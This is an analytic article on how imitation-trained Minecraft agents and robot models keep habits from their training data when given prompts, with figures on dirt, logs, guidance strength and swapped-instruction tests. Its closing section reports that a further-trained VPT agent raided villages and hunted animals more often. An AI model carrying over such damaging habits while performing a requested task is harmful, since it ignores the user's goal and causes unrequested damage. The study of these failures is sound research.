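Dirt is the only item for which Lifshitz and colleagues reported exact figures under several prompts. The table gives the average per episode with a 95% confidence interval.

| Prompt | Dirt collected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| "break a flower" | 0.7 | −0.2 to 1.6 |
| "collect seeds" | 2.7 | 0.9 to 4.5 |
| "dig as far as possible" | 3.9 | 2.8 to 5.0 |
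| "get dirt" | 9.2 | 5.7 to 12.7 |
| a longer prompt made of five short phrases about digging and gathering dirt | 26.7 | 19.9 to 33.5 |

Digging produces dirt, so the dirt collected under the digging prompt isn't leftover behaviour. Seeds come from breaking grass, and an agent prompted to collect them has no use for dirt. Any dirt it collects could therefore be leftover behaviour.

To tell whether the dirt collected under the seed prompt came from habit, we need to know how much dirt an unprompted agent collects. Lifshitz and colleagues don't give this number in their text, but we can calculate it from their statement that STEVE-1 collected 75 times as much. The unprompted agent averaged about 0.12 blocks per episode if they were using the short dirt prompt, or about 0.36 if they were using the long one.

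Either way, STEVE-1's average of 2.7 dirt blocks under the seed prompt is at least seven times the unprompted figure, and even the bottom of the interval, 0.9, is more than double it. A dirt-collecting habit carried over unchanged from unprompted VPT would explain at most about an eighth of the dirt. The rest must have another cause, most likely poor aim or the prompt itself.

Baker and colleagues also blamed poor aim for the extra dirt that their own agent collected. The flower prompt produced much less dirt, even though flowers grow on the ground just as grass does. Poor aim could still explain the difference, because breaking grass yields a seed only some of the time, so an agent collecting seeds has to swing repeatedly and has many more chances to miss. Dividing the dirt by the number of swings would show whether the agent missed at the same rate in both cases, but the team didn't record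 swings.

The prompt could have led to digging more directly. STEVE-1 receives a text prompt as the estimated embedding of a matching video, and a video of someone collecting seeds looks much like a video of digging, since both show a hand hitting something near the ground. MineCLIP's scores suggest that such confusions happen. In the tests with video prompts, the agent's results for digging and for getting dirt were mixed up.

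The team's longer seed prompt explicitly tells the agent to "punch the ground". An agent that follows this prompt will collect dirt, so the dirt can't count as a leftover human habit. The prompt also tells the agent to "run around in circles", so wandering would be part of the task too. The team added these phrases to make its prompts more specific, and the longer prompts did improve results, but the extra phrases make it harder to tell which behaviour the user asked for.

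Another possibility is that STEVE-1 had a dirt-collecting habit that unprompted VPT lacked. Part of its training data came from contractors building houses from scratch, which Baker and colleagues describe as made mostly of wood, sand and dirt. A player about to build such a house has good reason to collect dirt, and an agent that copies this player may do the same even when the prompt is about seeds.

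No test of STEVE-1 without a goal is available, so the flower prompt is the best substitute. If the agent has a general habit of collecting dirt, it should collect similar amounts under the flower and seed prompts. It collected about two more blocks of dirt per episode under the seed prompt, but the uncertainty in this difference is also about two blocks, so the true difference could be close to zero.

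Ten episodes are too few for a precise estimate. An average of 0.7 means the agent collected seven blocks of dirt across all ten episodes. If it had collected four blocks in one episode, three in another and none in the other eight, the average and interval would be exactly those in the table. Running 1,000 episodes per prompt, as Baker and colleagues did, would make the intervals about a tenth as wide.

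### When a prompt reduces an old habit

Log collection is clearer evidence that a prompt can weaken a habit. Lifshitz and colleagues found that STEVE-1 generally collected less of an item than the unprompted agent did when the prompt was unrelated to that item. For example, it collected fewer logs when told to break a flower. Chopping trees is a prominent part of VPT's unprompted play, so the flower prompt seems to have displaced some of this chopping.

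Some of the reduction may come from where the agent is or what it is looking at, as with the VPT agent that went searching for water. An agent that is underwater, staring at the sky or reading its inventory has little opportunity to chop trees. This explanation works less well for the flower prompt, because flowers and trees often grow close together.

The result fits the earlier derivation, in which a prompt removes an act only to the extent that the act interferes with the goal. Walking to a tree and chopping it leaves little of a ten-second stretch for breaking a flower, so a flower prompt should greatly reduce tree-chopping, while a wood prompt should barely affect flower-picking. The teams counted logs but not flowers, so they didn't measure the habit that should persist.

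Prompts can also stop an activity already under way. Lifshitz and colleagues prompted STEVE-1 to get dirt for 1,500 steps and then to build a tower for another 1,500. The agent collected dirt from the start. When the prompt changed, its average height began to rise quickly and its supply of dirt fell as it built. It completed the tower in half of the episodes. Prompting it to get wood and then make planks worked in 70%. Prompting for the tower or the planks from the start almost never worked.

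This is encouraging, because an imitation agent can get stuck copying its own recent behaviour. After more than a minute of digging, the earlier frames must have made STEVE-1 look very much like a player who digs, and the new prompt still changed what it did. But the switch was an easy one. Players who have just collected a lot of dirt often build with it, so the agent's history and its new prompt both favoured building. Switching from digging to an activity that rarely follows it would be a harder test.

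When later versions of STEVE-1 received the tower prompt from the start, they sometimes went off to collect logs before building a small tower. This resembled VPT's usual tree-chopping, but Lifshitz and colleagues think it was probably a response to the prompt, which was a video of a tower made of logs.

### How far the agents wandered

Both teams measured travel as the distance between the agent's starting point and the farthest point it reached. When prompted to travel, STEVE-1 went 4.3 times as far as unprompted VPT. Lifshitz and colleagues suspect that travelling was a relatively easy task because it is close to VPT's default behaviour. This would explain why travel stopped improving so early in training.

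Even if running around is the default, walking in a straighter line could explain why the prompt more than quadrupled the distance. Suppose an agent turns in a random direction every ten seconds. After 150 seconds it has walked 15 legs, but many of them cancel out, so it typically ends up only about four legs from where it began. An agent that walks straight ahead at the same speed ends up 15 legs away. On this kind of measure it has gone nearly four times as far, although both agents walked the same amount.

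Distance from the starting point is a poor measure of how much a prompted agent still wanders. An agent that is told to chop wood but circles a meadow for two minutes stays near its starting point, so it appears to be on task. An agent that walks directly to a distant forest appears to have wandered. Total path length would be more useful, and time spent moving away from the nearest tree would be better still.

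*GROOT* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives more direct evidence of wandering, though no count of it, in another Minecraft agent from the same period. The agent takes a video of about six seconds as its prompt. On some tasks, such as making obsidian by pouring water and lava together, it mixed the task with travelling around. Cai and colleagues consider this a bias from training. They trained the agent from scratch on the contractors' recordings, so the bias can't have come from VPT's weights, as STEVE-1's might have. When they adjusted the agent's choice of actions to suppress the travelling, it succeeded more often at making obsidian and at three other tasks, which suggests that at least some of the travelling had hindered it.

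## Giving the prompt more weight when actions are chosen

Lifshitz and colleagues found that STEVE-1 often fell back on VPT's usual behaviour even when it had a goal. They dealt with this by using classifier-free guidance to exaggerate the prompt's effect during play. Image generators use the same technique to make a picture match its caption more closely.

### Combining prompted and unprompted outputs

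Guidance requires a network that can act both with and without a goal, so the team left the goal out of 10% of STEVE-1's training inputs.

During play, the network processes every step twice, once with the goal and once without. Each pass gives every available action a logit, which is a score that determines how likely the agent is to choose that action. The team combined the two scores as follows:

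$$\text{guided logit} = (1+\lambda)\cdot\text{prompted logit} - \lambda\cdot\text{unprompted logit}$$

The number λ sets the strength of the guidance. At λ = 0, the agent uses the prompted logits alone. Suppose chopping has a logit of 2 with a prompt for wood and 1 without it, while wandering has a logit of 3 in both cases. At λ = 0, the agent is more likely to wander than to chop. At λ = 5, the logit for chopping becomes 6 × 2 − 5 × 1 = 7 and the one for wandering stays at 3, so the agent is much more likely to chop.

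A logit is the logarithm of an action's probability, plus a constant that is the same for every action. Adding and subtracting logits therefore multiplies and divides probabilities, and the guided policy is

$$\pi_\lambda(a \mid o, g) \propto p(a \mid o, g)\left(\frac{p(a \mid o, g)}{p(a \mid o)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

*ACG* (2025), a paper on guidance for robots, gives the same expression. As derived earlier, *p*(*a* | *o*, *g*) is proportional to *p*(*a* | *o*) *p*(*g* | *o*, *a*). Substituting this gives

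$$\pi_\lambda(a \mid o, g) \propto p(a \mid o)\, p(g \mid o, a)^{1+\lambda}$$

Stronger guidance gives more weight only to the chance that players who took the action went on to reach the goal. The unprompted policy still counts exactly once. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula and proves that, under ideal conditions, the guided policy is at least as good at reaching the goal as the unprompted one.

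### What the formula predicts for habits

In the wood example, players who chopped the tree were three times as likely to get wood as players who did anything else. Guidance raises this factor of three to the power 1 + λ:

| λ | Chop the tree | Wander | Pick flowers | Hit an animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.029 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
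| 5 | 0.995 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |

At a λ of 5, flower-picking falls from one choice in seven to about one in 730. Guidance makes all three detours rarer, but they still occur in the same 5:2:1 ratio as in unprompted play.

Giving the prompt more weight raises the agent's use of rare but effective acts the most. In the earlier example, the agent would use the rare but reliable trick for getting wood only 4.8% of the time with an ordinary prompt, but 99% of the time with λ at 5.

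Guidance can also overturn a strong habit. In the invented pickaxe example, asking for a wooden pickaxe cut the odds in favour of stone from 50:1 to 5:1. With λ at 1, guidance applies the prompt's tenfold effect twice, so the odds become 1:2 and the agent makes the wooden pickaxe two times out of three. If the network had never learned what "wooden" means, the prompt would have no effect for guidance to amplify. Turning up λ could therefore help researchers tell a strong habit from a misunderstood prompt.

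On the open plain, where no action is more likely than another to lead to wood, guidance has no effect, and the agent wanders half the time at any λ.

These predictions all follow from the formula, which assumes the network has learned both sets of probabilities exactly. Real networks only approximate them, and a high λ magnifies their errors.

### Gains in Minecraft

By tuning λ, Lifshitz and colleagues got STEVE-1 to travel 1.7 times as far as it did at λ = 0 and to collect 7.5 times as much dirt, 15 times as much wood and 23 times as many seeds. The amounts of wood and dirt peaked at a λ of about 5 to 7 and declined at higher values.

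The increase in wood is much larger than in the worked example, where the chance of getting wood would rise only from 37% to 60%. One reason may be that breaking a log takes about 60 consecutive steps of chopping, and a player who stops partway has to start again. If the agent has a 95% chance of continuing to chop at each step, it will break the log only about 5% of the time. If guidance raises that chance to 99.5%, it will succeed 74% of the time, which is 16 times as often. This can't be the whole explanation, because the largest gain was in seeds, which come from tall grass that breaks in a single hit.

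The team also tested whether removing the goal from some training inputs helped. They trained one version of STEVE-1 this way and another that always had a goal, each on 100 million frames. Without guidance, the version that always had a goal did slightly better on a few measures. With λ at 3, the version trained partly without goals collected two to three times as many items as the other, which couldn't use guidance because it had never learned to act without a goal.

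Guidance made little difference to distance travelled in this comparison. Judging by the formula, this may be because VPT already runs around by default, so a prompt to travel changes the odds only slightly and leaves guidance little to amplify. The test also used a fixed λ and goals at most 50 steps ahead, which may be why it didn't reproduce the 1.7-fold gain.

We would expect more wood if guidance removed detours, but steadier chopping could also produce it. The team didn't count detours at different values of λ, so their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

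The main tests used strong guidance, with λ at 6 for text prompts and 7 for video prompts. Some of the odd behaviour, such as exploring more often than swimming when prompted to swim, therefore seems to persist even under strong guidance. This fits the open-plain case. When there is no water nearby, no action is much more likely than the others to lead to swimming within ten seconds, so the agent acts much as it would without a prompt.

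Guidance can also strengthen behavior that the network wrongly associates with a prompt. If the network partly associates a prompt for seeds with digging, raising λ will make the agent dig more. This may be partly why STEVE-1 collected dirt under the seed prompt. Comparing the dirt collected at λ = 0 and λ = 6 would test this, because guidance should reduce digging if it is an unrelated habit but increase it if the prompt encourages it.

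### Why too much guidance fails

Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2023), in *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models*, found that strong guidance can push an agent towards unusual behaviour. They trained a simulated robot arm on 566 human demonstrations in a kitchen, where each person completed four tasks, such as opening a microwave. The arm had no goal prompt, and the researchers instead applied guidance to its observations by contrasting the network's output with and without an observation.

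Without guidance, the arm completed four tasks in 63% of runs. This fell to 61% at a guidance weight of 1, 45% at 4 and 8% at 8. The human demonstrators started with the bottom burner of the stove only 10% of the time. The arm did so in 7% of runs without guidance and 25% at a weight of 8. In another 26% of runs at that weight, it started with some other unusual task or failed to complete any.

Pearce and colleagues explain that this kind of guidance favours actions that are specific to a particular observation. Moving the arm forward, for instance, is useful in many situations, so it is a weak clue to what the robot is seeing. Guidance therefore makes the agent less likely to choose it, even when it is sensible. The researchers recommend against using guidance to condition an agent on its observations.

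Their result doesn't carry over directly to STEVE-1, which receives the screen image in both passes. Only the goal differs between the passes, so guidance amplifies only the goal's effect.

Small errors in the network's estimates could still make STEVE-1 behave oddly. Suppose players in the meadow open their inventory in one choice out of 1,000, whether or not they go on to get wood. The network estimates this rate correctly when given a prompt, but puts it at one in 5,000 when there is no prompt. This mistake barely affects the training loss because the act is so rare. Guidance then makes the agent more likely to open the inventory, as if doing so led to wood. With the other numbers from the wood example, the agent would open it on 0.1% of choices at λ = 0, about 14% at λ = 5 and about 47% at λ = 7. Errors like this would produce a peak followed by a decline, as in STEVE-1's results, although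 Lifshitz and colleagues don't say what caused that pattern.

The formula would have another weakness even if the network made no errors. Its chance of reaching the goal after an action is based on players who then continued in their usual way. A strongly guided agent continues differently, so the players' success rate predicts its own less accurately. Frans and colleagues describe guidance as a single improvement step and note that finding the best policy would generally take many.

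They tested it on 24 simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, using the equivalent of λ = 2. Compared with the same kind of agent without guidance, average success rose on 17 tasks, fell on three and stayed the same on four. Success at handling a single cube using camera images rose from 13% to 37%, and success in a giant maze rose from 4% to 30%. Many of the other changes were smaller than the variation between training runs.

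### Guidance in later game agents and robots

Google's SIMA, a game agent that learned from human play, uses the same formula as STEVE-1. According to *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024), guidance substantially improved how well SIMA followed instructions. Without guidance, it still did better than a version that had never received any instructions. SIMA's tests penalise some detours that STEVE-1's would have missed. In many tasks, for example, the agent fails immediately if it interacts with a distractor object.

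More recent work on guidance has focused on robots. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) lists guidance among current methods for making robots follow instructions more closely. A robot's training data often contains only a few tasks for each scene, so the robot can learn to associate the scene with a task and ignore the instruction.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested this by giving robot models new instructions in simulated scenes where the models had learned to do something else. They produced the no-instruction output in two ways, with the same network after removing the instruction and with a separate network trained only on images. The table shows average results for two of the models, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT.

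| Model | Guidance | Completed the new task | Completed the old task instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | None | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| π0.5 | Same network | 16.8% | 43.5% |
| π0.5 | Separate network | 21.7% | 36.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | None | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Separate network | 2.1% | 41.0% |

These figures measure leftover behaviour directly, because completing the old task doesn't serve the new instruction. Guidance reduced this behaviour considerably, but even when guidance used a separate network, π0.5 completed the old task more often than the new one. For OpenVLA-OFT, guidance nearly halved the old behaviour, but the robot still almost never carried out the new instruction. Weakening a habit helps little if the agent can't do the alternative, and Fang and colleagues point out that guidance can't create a missing skill.

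They used much weaker guidance than Lifshitz and colleagues did, equivalent to a λ of 0.5 for π0.5 and 2 for OpenVLA-OFT. Stronger guidance made the robots' movements less accurate. One likely reason is that the method combines movements instead of the probabilities of different actions. If the instruction shifts the planned position of the gripper 10 centimetres to the left, a λ of 0.5 increases the shift to 15 centimetres, which may take the gripper past the object.

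*Habilis-β* (2026) also reports that strong guidance can make a robot move too aggressively. It proposes keeping the direction of the guided output but scaling its size back to that of the ordinary prompted output. *VQActFlow* (2026) instead applies guidance to the robot's choice among a fixed set of action codes, which is closer to how STEVE-1 chooses between key presses.

Removing instructions from some training inputs, as Lifshitz and colleagues did with goals, worked badly for π0.5. In one set of tests, a version trained this way completed the new task 3.7% of the time with guidance, while the ordinary model completed it 24.4% of the time without guidance and 27.3% with it. Fang and colleagues conclude that training with missing instructions made the model rely even more on visual input.

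Robots may be especially prone to this because the scene often reveals the task. In an experiment from *LangForce* (2026), a robot model trained without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that had them. A Minecraft meadow reveals much less about what the player will do next, so the goal is more useful to a network that predicts players' actions.

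## Tests with missing, swapped and conflicting instructions

Neither the VPT team nor the STEVE-1 team counted short detours, such as picking a flower on the way to a tree, which should be the habits most likely to persist when the agent is given a goal. To measure them, researchers would have to run the same agent from the same starting points with and without a goal, then find out how often people with that goal take the same detours. Teams working on newer game agents have made parts of this comparison. Robotics researchers have done more tests with missing and swapped instructions, and have found that some robots hardly use the instruction.

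### Counting a habit with and without a prompt

Suppose a team wants to know whether a Minecraft agent still picks flowers when its prompt is "collect wood". They save a set of starting positions and run the agent many times from each one, sometimes with the wood prompt and sometimes with no prompt. They also try an irrelevant prompt, such as "collect dirt", and a conflicting prompt, such as "dig straight down", which the agent can't follow while picking flowers.

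The starting positions have to match because the surroundings limit what the agent can do. An agent that starts in a desert won't pick many flowers under any prompt.

A conflicting prompt works better if it names something to do instead of something to avoid. Hindsight relabelling only produces goals that players reached, so an agent trained this way has had no practice following a prompt like "Don't pick flowers", and the word "flowers" might even make it pick more of them. The conflict can also come from the situation, as when VPT had the materials for a stone pickaxe but was prompted to make a wooden one.

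The team can then calculate a simple ratio for each side behaviour:

$$R = \frac{\text{rate under the prompt}}{\text{rate with no prompt}}$$

If *R* is 1, the behaviour is as common as it was without a prompt, and if *R* is 0, it has disappeared. A value well above 1 means the prompt encourages the behaviour, which suggests a useful detour or a misread prompt more than an old habit. For STEVE-1's dirt collection under its seed prompt, *R* was at least 7, although the unprompted runs in that comparison came from VPT.

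For the exact imitator described earlier, the ratio for an act *a* is

$$R = \frac{p(a \mid o, g)}{p(a \mid o)} = \frac{p(g \mid o, a)}{p(g \mid o)}$$

*R* is the chance that players reached the goal after the act, divided by their average chance of reaching it. In the meadow example, players got wood 20% of the time after picking a flower and 28% of the time overall, so *R* is 0.71. An agent that copies only the players who got wood should therefore pick flowers about 71% as often as players do overall.

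The next table uses invented numbers to show how the full comparison might turn out. "Free" minutes are those not spent chopping or digging.

| Who is playing | Flowers in 10 minutes | *R* | Free minutes | Flowers per free minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, no prompt | 5.4 | 1 | 9 | 0.6 |
| Agent, "collect wood" | 3.0 | 0.56 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Agent, "collect dirt" | 3.6 | 0.67 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Agent, "dig straight down" | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
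| People collecting wood | 0.4 | – | 4 | 0.1 |

The wood prompt nearly halves the number of flowers the agent picks, but only because four more minutes of chopping leave less time for picking them. In its free time, the agent still picks 0.6 flowers per minute, as it did before. The digging prompt also only reduces the time available, and its ratio is very low because there are no flowers underground. If the wood prompt had lowered the rate per free minute to 0.1, it would have changed how the agent behaves between trees.

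People who want wood also pick the occasional flower, perhaps because it was in the way or because they missed the tree. The agent should therefore be compared with them rather than with a player who never picks flowers. In this example, the agent picks 2.6 more flowers in ten minutes than they do. That is a reasonable estimate of its leftover behaviour if its aim is as good as theirs. If its aim is worse, some of the extra flowers are accidents, and the team would also need to count missed swings.

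Averages can hide how the habit varies between episodes. An average of three flowers per episode could mean the agent picks about three every time, or that it ignores the wood in one episode out of ten and picks 30. The earlier sightseer example suggests both patterns are possible, so the team should report each episode separately.

### What success rates leave out

Most tests of prompted agents report how often the agent completes the task, which depends heavily on the time limit. Suppose a task takes a minute of direct work and an agent spends half its time on other things. It finishes in two minutes, so with the same habits it passes every time when the limit is 150 seconds and fails every time when the limit is 90 seconds.

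Human players run into the same problem. *SIMA 2* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, compared a game agent built on the company's Gemini model with experienced players. Some tasks had time limits as short as three seconds, and the players often ran out of time because they weren't paying attention at the start, the connection lagged or the controls were fiddly. They did better without the limits. Their failures under time pressure don't suggest that they were pursuing another goal.

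Low skill can also look like ignoring the goal. The team recruited people who had played video games but never Minecraft, gave them written instructions on the basics and recorded their first attempts. These players succeeded about 19% of the time on a sample of 16 tasks, though they presumably understood the tasks and were trying to complete them. An agent with the same score might also be pursuing the goal, or it might be wandering around. The team found that people tended to fail because they ran out of time, while agents tended to fail because they explored badly. Wandering left over from imitation could contribute to bad exploration, but so could not knowing where to look.

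An agent's success rate can also include successes that come from habit rather than from following the prompt. *GROOT-2* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested several agents, including VPT without a prompt, on 100 Minecraft tasks, with 30 attempts at each. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts for five of the eight task groups.

| Tasks | VPT, no prompt | STEVE-1, text prompt | GROOT-2, text prompt |
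|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 20 | 9 | 43 |
| Combat | 11 | 12 | 40 |
| Mining | 7 | 6 | 37 |
| Planting | 22 | 33 | 75 |
| Riding | 7 | 54 | 46 |

VPT completed a fifth of the hunting attempts without receiving any information about the task, because it hunts by default and sometimes happened to kill the right animal. STEVE-1's 12% in combat is poor evidence that it follows combat prompts, since an unprompted agent scored 11%. Its 54% in riding is much better evidence that it follows riding prompts, because VPT rarely rides anything by default.

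STEVE-1 was prompted to hunt but succeeded about half as often as VPT did without a prompt. It may have matched the prompts to the wrong behavior, or its extra training may have made it worse at chasing animals. Running STEVE-1 without a prompt would help separate these explanations.

GROOT-2 succeeded more often than unprompted VPT in every group, by a factor of about 2 in hunting and up to 11 in breeding animals. It must have been using its prompts, because no single habit would raise success at so many different activities.

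### What newer game agents show

*Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* describes a test of how far SIMA, the 2024 predecessor of SIMA 2, could get on habit alone. On a set of tasks from the space exploration game *No Man's Sky*, a version of the agent that had never received instructions succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary agent and 60% for experienced human players.

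If the two agents are equally skilled, following plausible habits could therefore account for about a third of SIMA's successes, and the instructions must account for most of the rest. Comparing the agents isn't quite the same as removing the prompt from SIMA itself, because the version without language was trained differently and may have learned different skills.

The team chose situations in which the agent needed the instruction. If a scene contains a knife, a cutting board and a carrot, an agent can guess that it should cut the carrot. They recommend giving several different instructions from the same starting point, so that a lucky guess helps less.

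The team also told its human judges, who had all played the game for at least 16 hours, to fail an agent that did something irrelevant before completing its task. The judges assessed human players in the same way, without knowing that they were watching people. Some players failed because they did unnecessary things first, such as opening their starship's menu when the task was to recharge a mining tool.

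This is evidence that people with a clear goal also take detours, and it supports using a human baseline. But SIMA's 66% failure rate combines episodes in which it took a detour with episodes in which it couldn't do the task at all, and we can't tell from the overall figure how many there were of each.

SIMA 2's tests were stricter. Some limited how many actions the agent could take after completing the task, so it would fail if it finished and then wandered off. To teach it to stand still, the team also trained it on examples in which nothing happens after the task is complete. Baker and colleagues had done the opposite when they deleted VPT's idle frames. How much idleness is right evidently depends on whether the agent has anything left to do.

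On average, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA in the games it had trained on, and came close to the human players' success rate. The stricter tests make it harder for an agent that wanders to score well, but they count wandering only after the task is done and only in some tasks.

For another part of the project, the team had Gemini watch videos of the agent and score them out of 100. The scoring instructions covered both task completion and what the team call "directedness", which means avoiding unnecessary actions. An agent could lose points for failing or for taking detours, and readers can't tell which from a single score of 70. Publishing the directedness score separately would give a rough measure of leftover behaviour, although it would rely on Gemini's judgement of which actions were necessary.

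The SIMA 2 data would also allow a test of where detours come from. Some players played freely and described their actions afterwards, and the team notes that these descriptions aren't causally tied to what the players intended. Other players followed live instructions from a second person watching them. Someone following an instruction has less reason to stop for a flower, and if they do, the label came before the detour. If labels written afterwards are a major cause of leftover behaviour, an agent trained only on live instructions should show less of it.

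For *Optimus-2* (2025), Li, Xie and colleagues gave STEVE-1 instructions in Minecraft, recorded its play, and kept only the attempts that succeeded within two minutes. They trained their own agent on these recordings and on recordings of OpenAI's contractors playing. The time limit should remove attempts in which STEVE-1 wandered for a long time, but an attempt with a five-second detour would normally be kept. Any short habits that STEVE-1 had learned from people could therefore pass to the new agent through its recordings.

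The training also rewarded similarity to unprompted VPT. Alongside the usual cloning loss, Li and colleagues added a penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_a p_{\mathrm{VPT}}(a \mid o)\,\log \frac{p_{\mathrm{VPT}}(a \mid o)}{p_{\mathrm{new}}(a \mid o, g)}$$

The penalty was meant to pass on VPT's knowledge of the game, but it applies to VPT's habits too. Suppose VPT picks a flower on 20% of choices. If the new agent does so on 2% of choices, the divergence is 0.30. At 0.2% it rises to 0.74, and if the agent never picks flowers it is infinite. When the recordings contain less flower picking than this, the cloning loss favors picking fewer flowers, so the result depends on the relative weights of the cloning loss and the penalty.

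The new agent collected an average of 15.0 logs and 25.7 blocks of stone, compared with 11.0 logs and 3.2 blocks for STEVE-1. Li and colleagues counted only the item each task asked for, so these figures show that the agent got better at collecting on request. Counting the dirt and seeds in the agent's inventory at the end of the log task would have given some idea of what else it did.

In 2023, Cai and colleagues collected most of what a full comparison would need. To test GROOT, the predecessor of GROOT-2, they recorded it alongside STEVE-1, unprompted VPT and three experienced human players on the same 30 Minecraft tasks, in clips of 600 steps, or 30 seconds. Ten other players then compared pairs of clips, mostly by how much of the task was completed. For the snow golem task, for instance, they ranked clips by whether the player had placed no blocks, placed one type of block, placed both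 types or finished the golem. A player who ran in circles before finishing would have scored as well as one who built the golem directly. Counting how often each player or agent ran in circles in the existing clips would be an easy way to start measuring leftover behaviour.

No one appears to have published counts of wandering or unrequested collecting, with and without a prompt, for any of these newer game agents. STEVE-1's figures for logs and dirt are still the closest available. *Game-TARS* (2025) reports twice the best earlier success rate in Minecraft, but success rates don't measure these habits.

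### Robots that do the usual task anyway

Robotics researchers have run more tests that remove or change the instruction, many of them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The robots learn by imitation from 50 demonstrations of each task. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) explains that LIBERO groups its tasks by the kind of variation they test. In LIBERO-Goal, for example, the goal changes while the objects and their layout stay the same.

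A standard test uses the same pairings of scene and instruction as the training data, so a robot can do well by recognising the scene and repeating what it learned there. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) calls on researchers to abandon such misleading tests and check whether robots have done more than memorise tasks.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) reworded the instructions, and one robot model, OpenVLA-OFT, still succeeded 81.5% of the time, compared with 97.1% with the original wording. It might have understood the new wording, or it might not have needed an instruction at all. To find out, they removed the instructions. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate hardly changed in the group of tasks that vary the object, and it fell substantially only in the group with the longest tasks.

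Fei and colleagues then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the usual alphabet soup. Success dropped to almost nothing, and in individual runs the robot still tended to go for the original object. The drop in success alone could have been due to a lack of skill, because the robot had not practised reaching for the new object in that scene.

Fei and colleagues' own results suggest that they go too far in concluding that almost all of the models they tested ignore instructions. When they changed only the wording of the instructions, the success rate of an older model, OpenVLA, fell from 76.5% to 26.8%, and that of another model, π0, fell from 94.2% to 61.0%. A model that ignored its instructions would have done as well as before, so the wording clearly affected these two models, even if they didn't interpret it very well.

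*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports a larger experiment, with 21,350 episodes for OpenVLA-OFT. The researchers kept the starting state fixed and gave the robot the instruction for another task that was possible in the same scene. They also made the correct instruction less readable in six levels, from the original sentence to gibberish and finally an empty string.

The results depended on whether the robot could identify the task from the scene alone. In LIBERO-Object, each target object comes with its own arrangement of other objects, so the layout is enough to identify the task, and OpenVLA-OFT ignored the instruction. In LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share one scene, so the robot needs the instruction to choose between them. When the instruction became unreadable, the robot performed a default task, either turning on the stove or putting the bowl on it.

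The default task can produce a misleading success rate. If researchers test all ten tasks equally often and the robot always turns on the stove, it will succeed 10% of the time, but only in the trials where turning on the stove was the assigned task. Researchers could mistake this for a weak ability to follow damaged instructions.

This result is hard to reconcile with that of Fei and colleagues, who tested the same model and saw a large drop only on the longest tasks. With ten possible goals in one scene, a robot without an instruction should usually choose the wrong one, unless it can identify the task from some small difference between the starting positions.

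An empty instruction can also disrupt a robot's behavior because it is unfamiliar. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) includes a test that replaces every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". This removes the goal but still gives the network a sentence to process, so comparing the results with those from an empty string would help show whether the missing text itself causes problems.

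The earlier formula explains why a robot would learn to disregard its instructions. If every demonstration in a scene has the same goal *g*, then *p*(*g* | *o*) is 1, and so is *p*(*g* | *o*, *a*) for every action in the demonstrations. The formula then gives

$$p(a \mid o, g) = p(a \mid o)$$

The best prediction of the demonstrator's action is the same with and without the instruction, so training doesn't teach the network to use it. A swapped instruction names a goal that never occurred in that scene, so the combination has zero probability in the data and the formula doesn't specify what the robot should do. OpenVLA-OFT evidently relies on the scene in such cases, where a person would follow the instruction.

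Cai and colleagues describe a related problem in training agents such as GROOT-2, which convert a video prompt into a compact code. If the code carries too little information, it stops affecting what the agent does, which is called posterior collapse. If it carries too much, the agent copies the movements in the video instead of their purpose. In their example, the video shows someone walking to a diamond and mining it, and an agent that copies the movements in a different place walks into lava. Such an agent would also copy any detours in the video, so researchers using video prompts should check that an apparent habit didn't come from the clip they chose.

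These tests can distinguish an agent that ignores its prompt from one that follows it with detours. If an agent ignores the prompt, changing the prompt has no effect on its behavior. An agent that follows the prompt but has inherited detours will change its main activity and keep most of its side activities. OpenVLA-OFT fits the first pattern in LIBERO-Object. SIMA can't be ignoring its instructions, since they roughly tripled its success rate, but it may well take detours. An agent can also fall between the two patterns. In the tests by Fang and colleagues, π0.5 usually carried out the old task but sometimes completed the new one.

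Robots can also rely too heavily on the instruction. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes robot models in which shortcuts learned from the instruction override what the cameras show. Such a robot would pass a test that checks whether it ignores instructions, but still fail to do what the user wanted.

The LIBERO tests are much less informative about wandering and collecting, because the demonstrations contain little of either. *VLA-OS* (2025) describes a common way of cleaning them that removes every step on which the arm barely moves and every demonstration that fails when replayed. The demonstrators also had a specific task to complete, unlike people playing Minecraft for fun. A robot that goes for the soup instead of the tomato sauce has kept an old task that its demonstrators were trying to do, not the kind of aimless habit that may make a Minecraft agent stop for flowers.

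## Griefing and other harmful behaviour

Minecraft players loot villages, kill animals and sometimes attack villagers, and an agent trained on recordings of their play could learn to do the same. These habits cause damage, whereas wandering and picking flowers only waste time. No one appears to have published how often prompted imitation agents grief, and studies of toxic or team-harming play by such agents are hard to find. Most of the evidence comes from incidents that researchers noticed while studying something else.

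Griefing means doing harm for its own sake, and a video rarely shows whether an agent was doing that. An agent that breaks down a villager's door could be imitating human vandalism, but it could also be collecting wood or pursuing another goal.

### Village raids and hunting

Baker and colleagues trained VPT further on recordings of contractors who had ten minutes to build a basic house. The new agent was much better at crafting and also raided villages and hunted animals more often than the original VPT. They mention the raids and hunting in passing and give no rates. The original VPT already took items from village chests, so the raids probably involved much the same behaviour.

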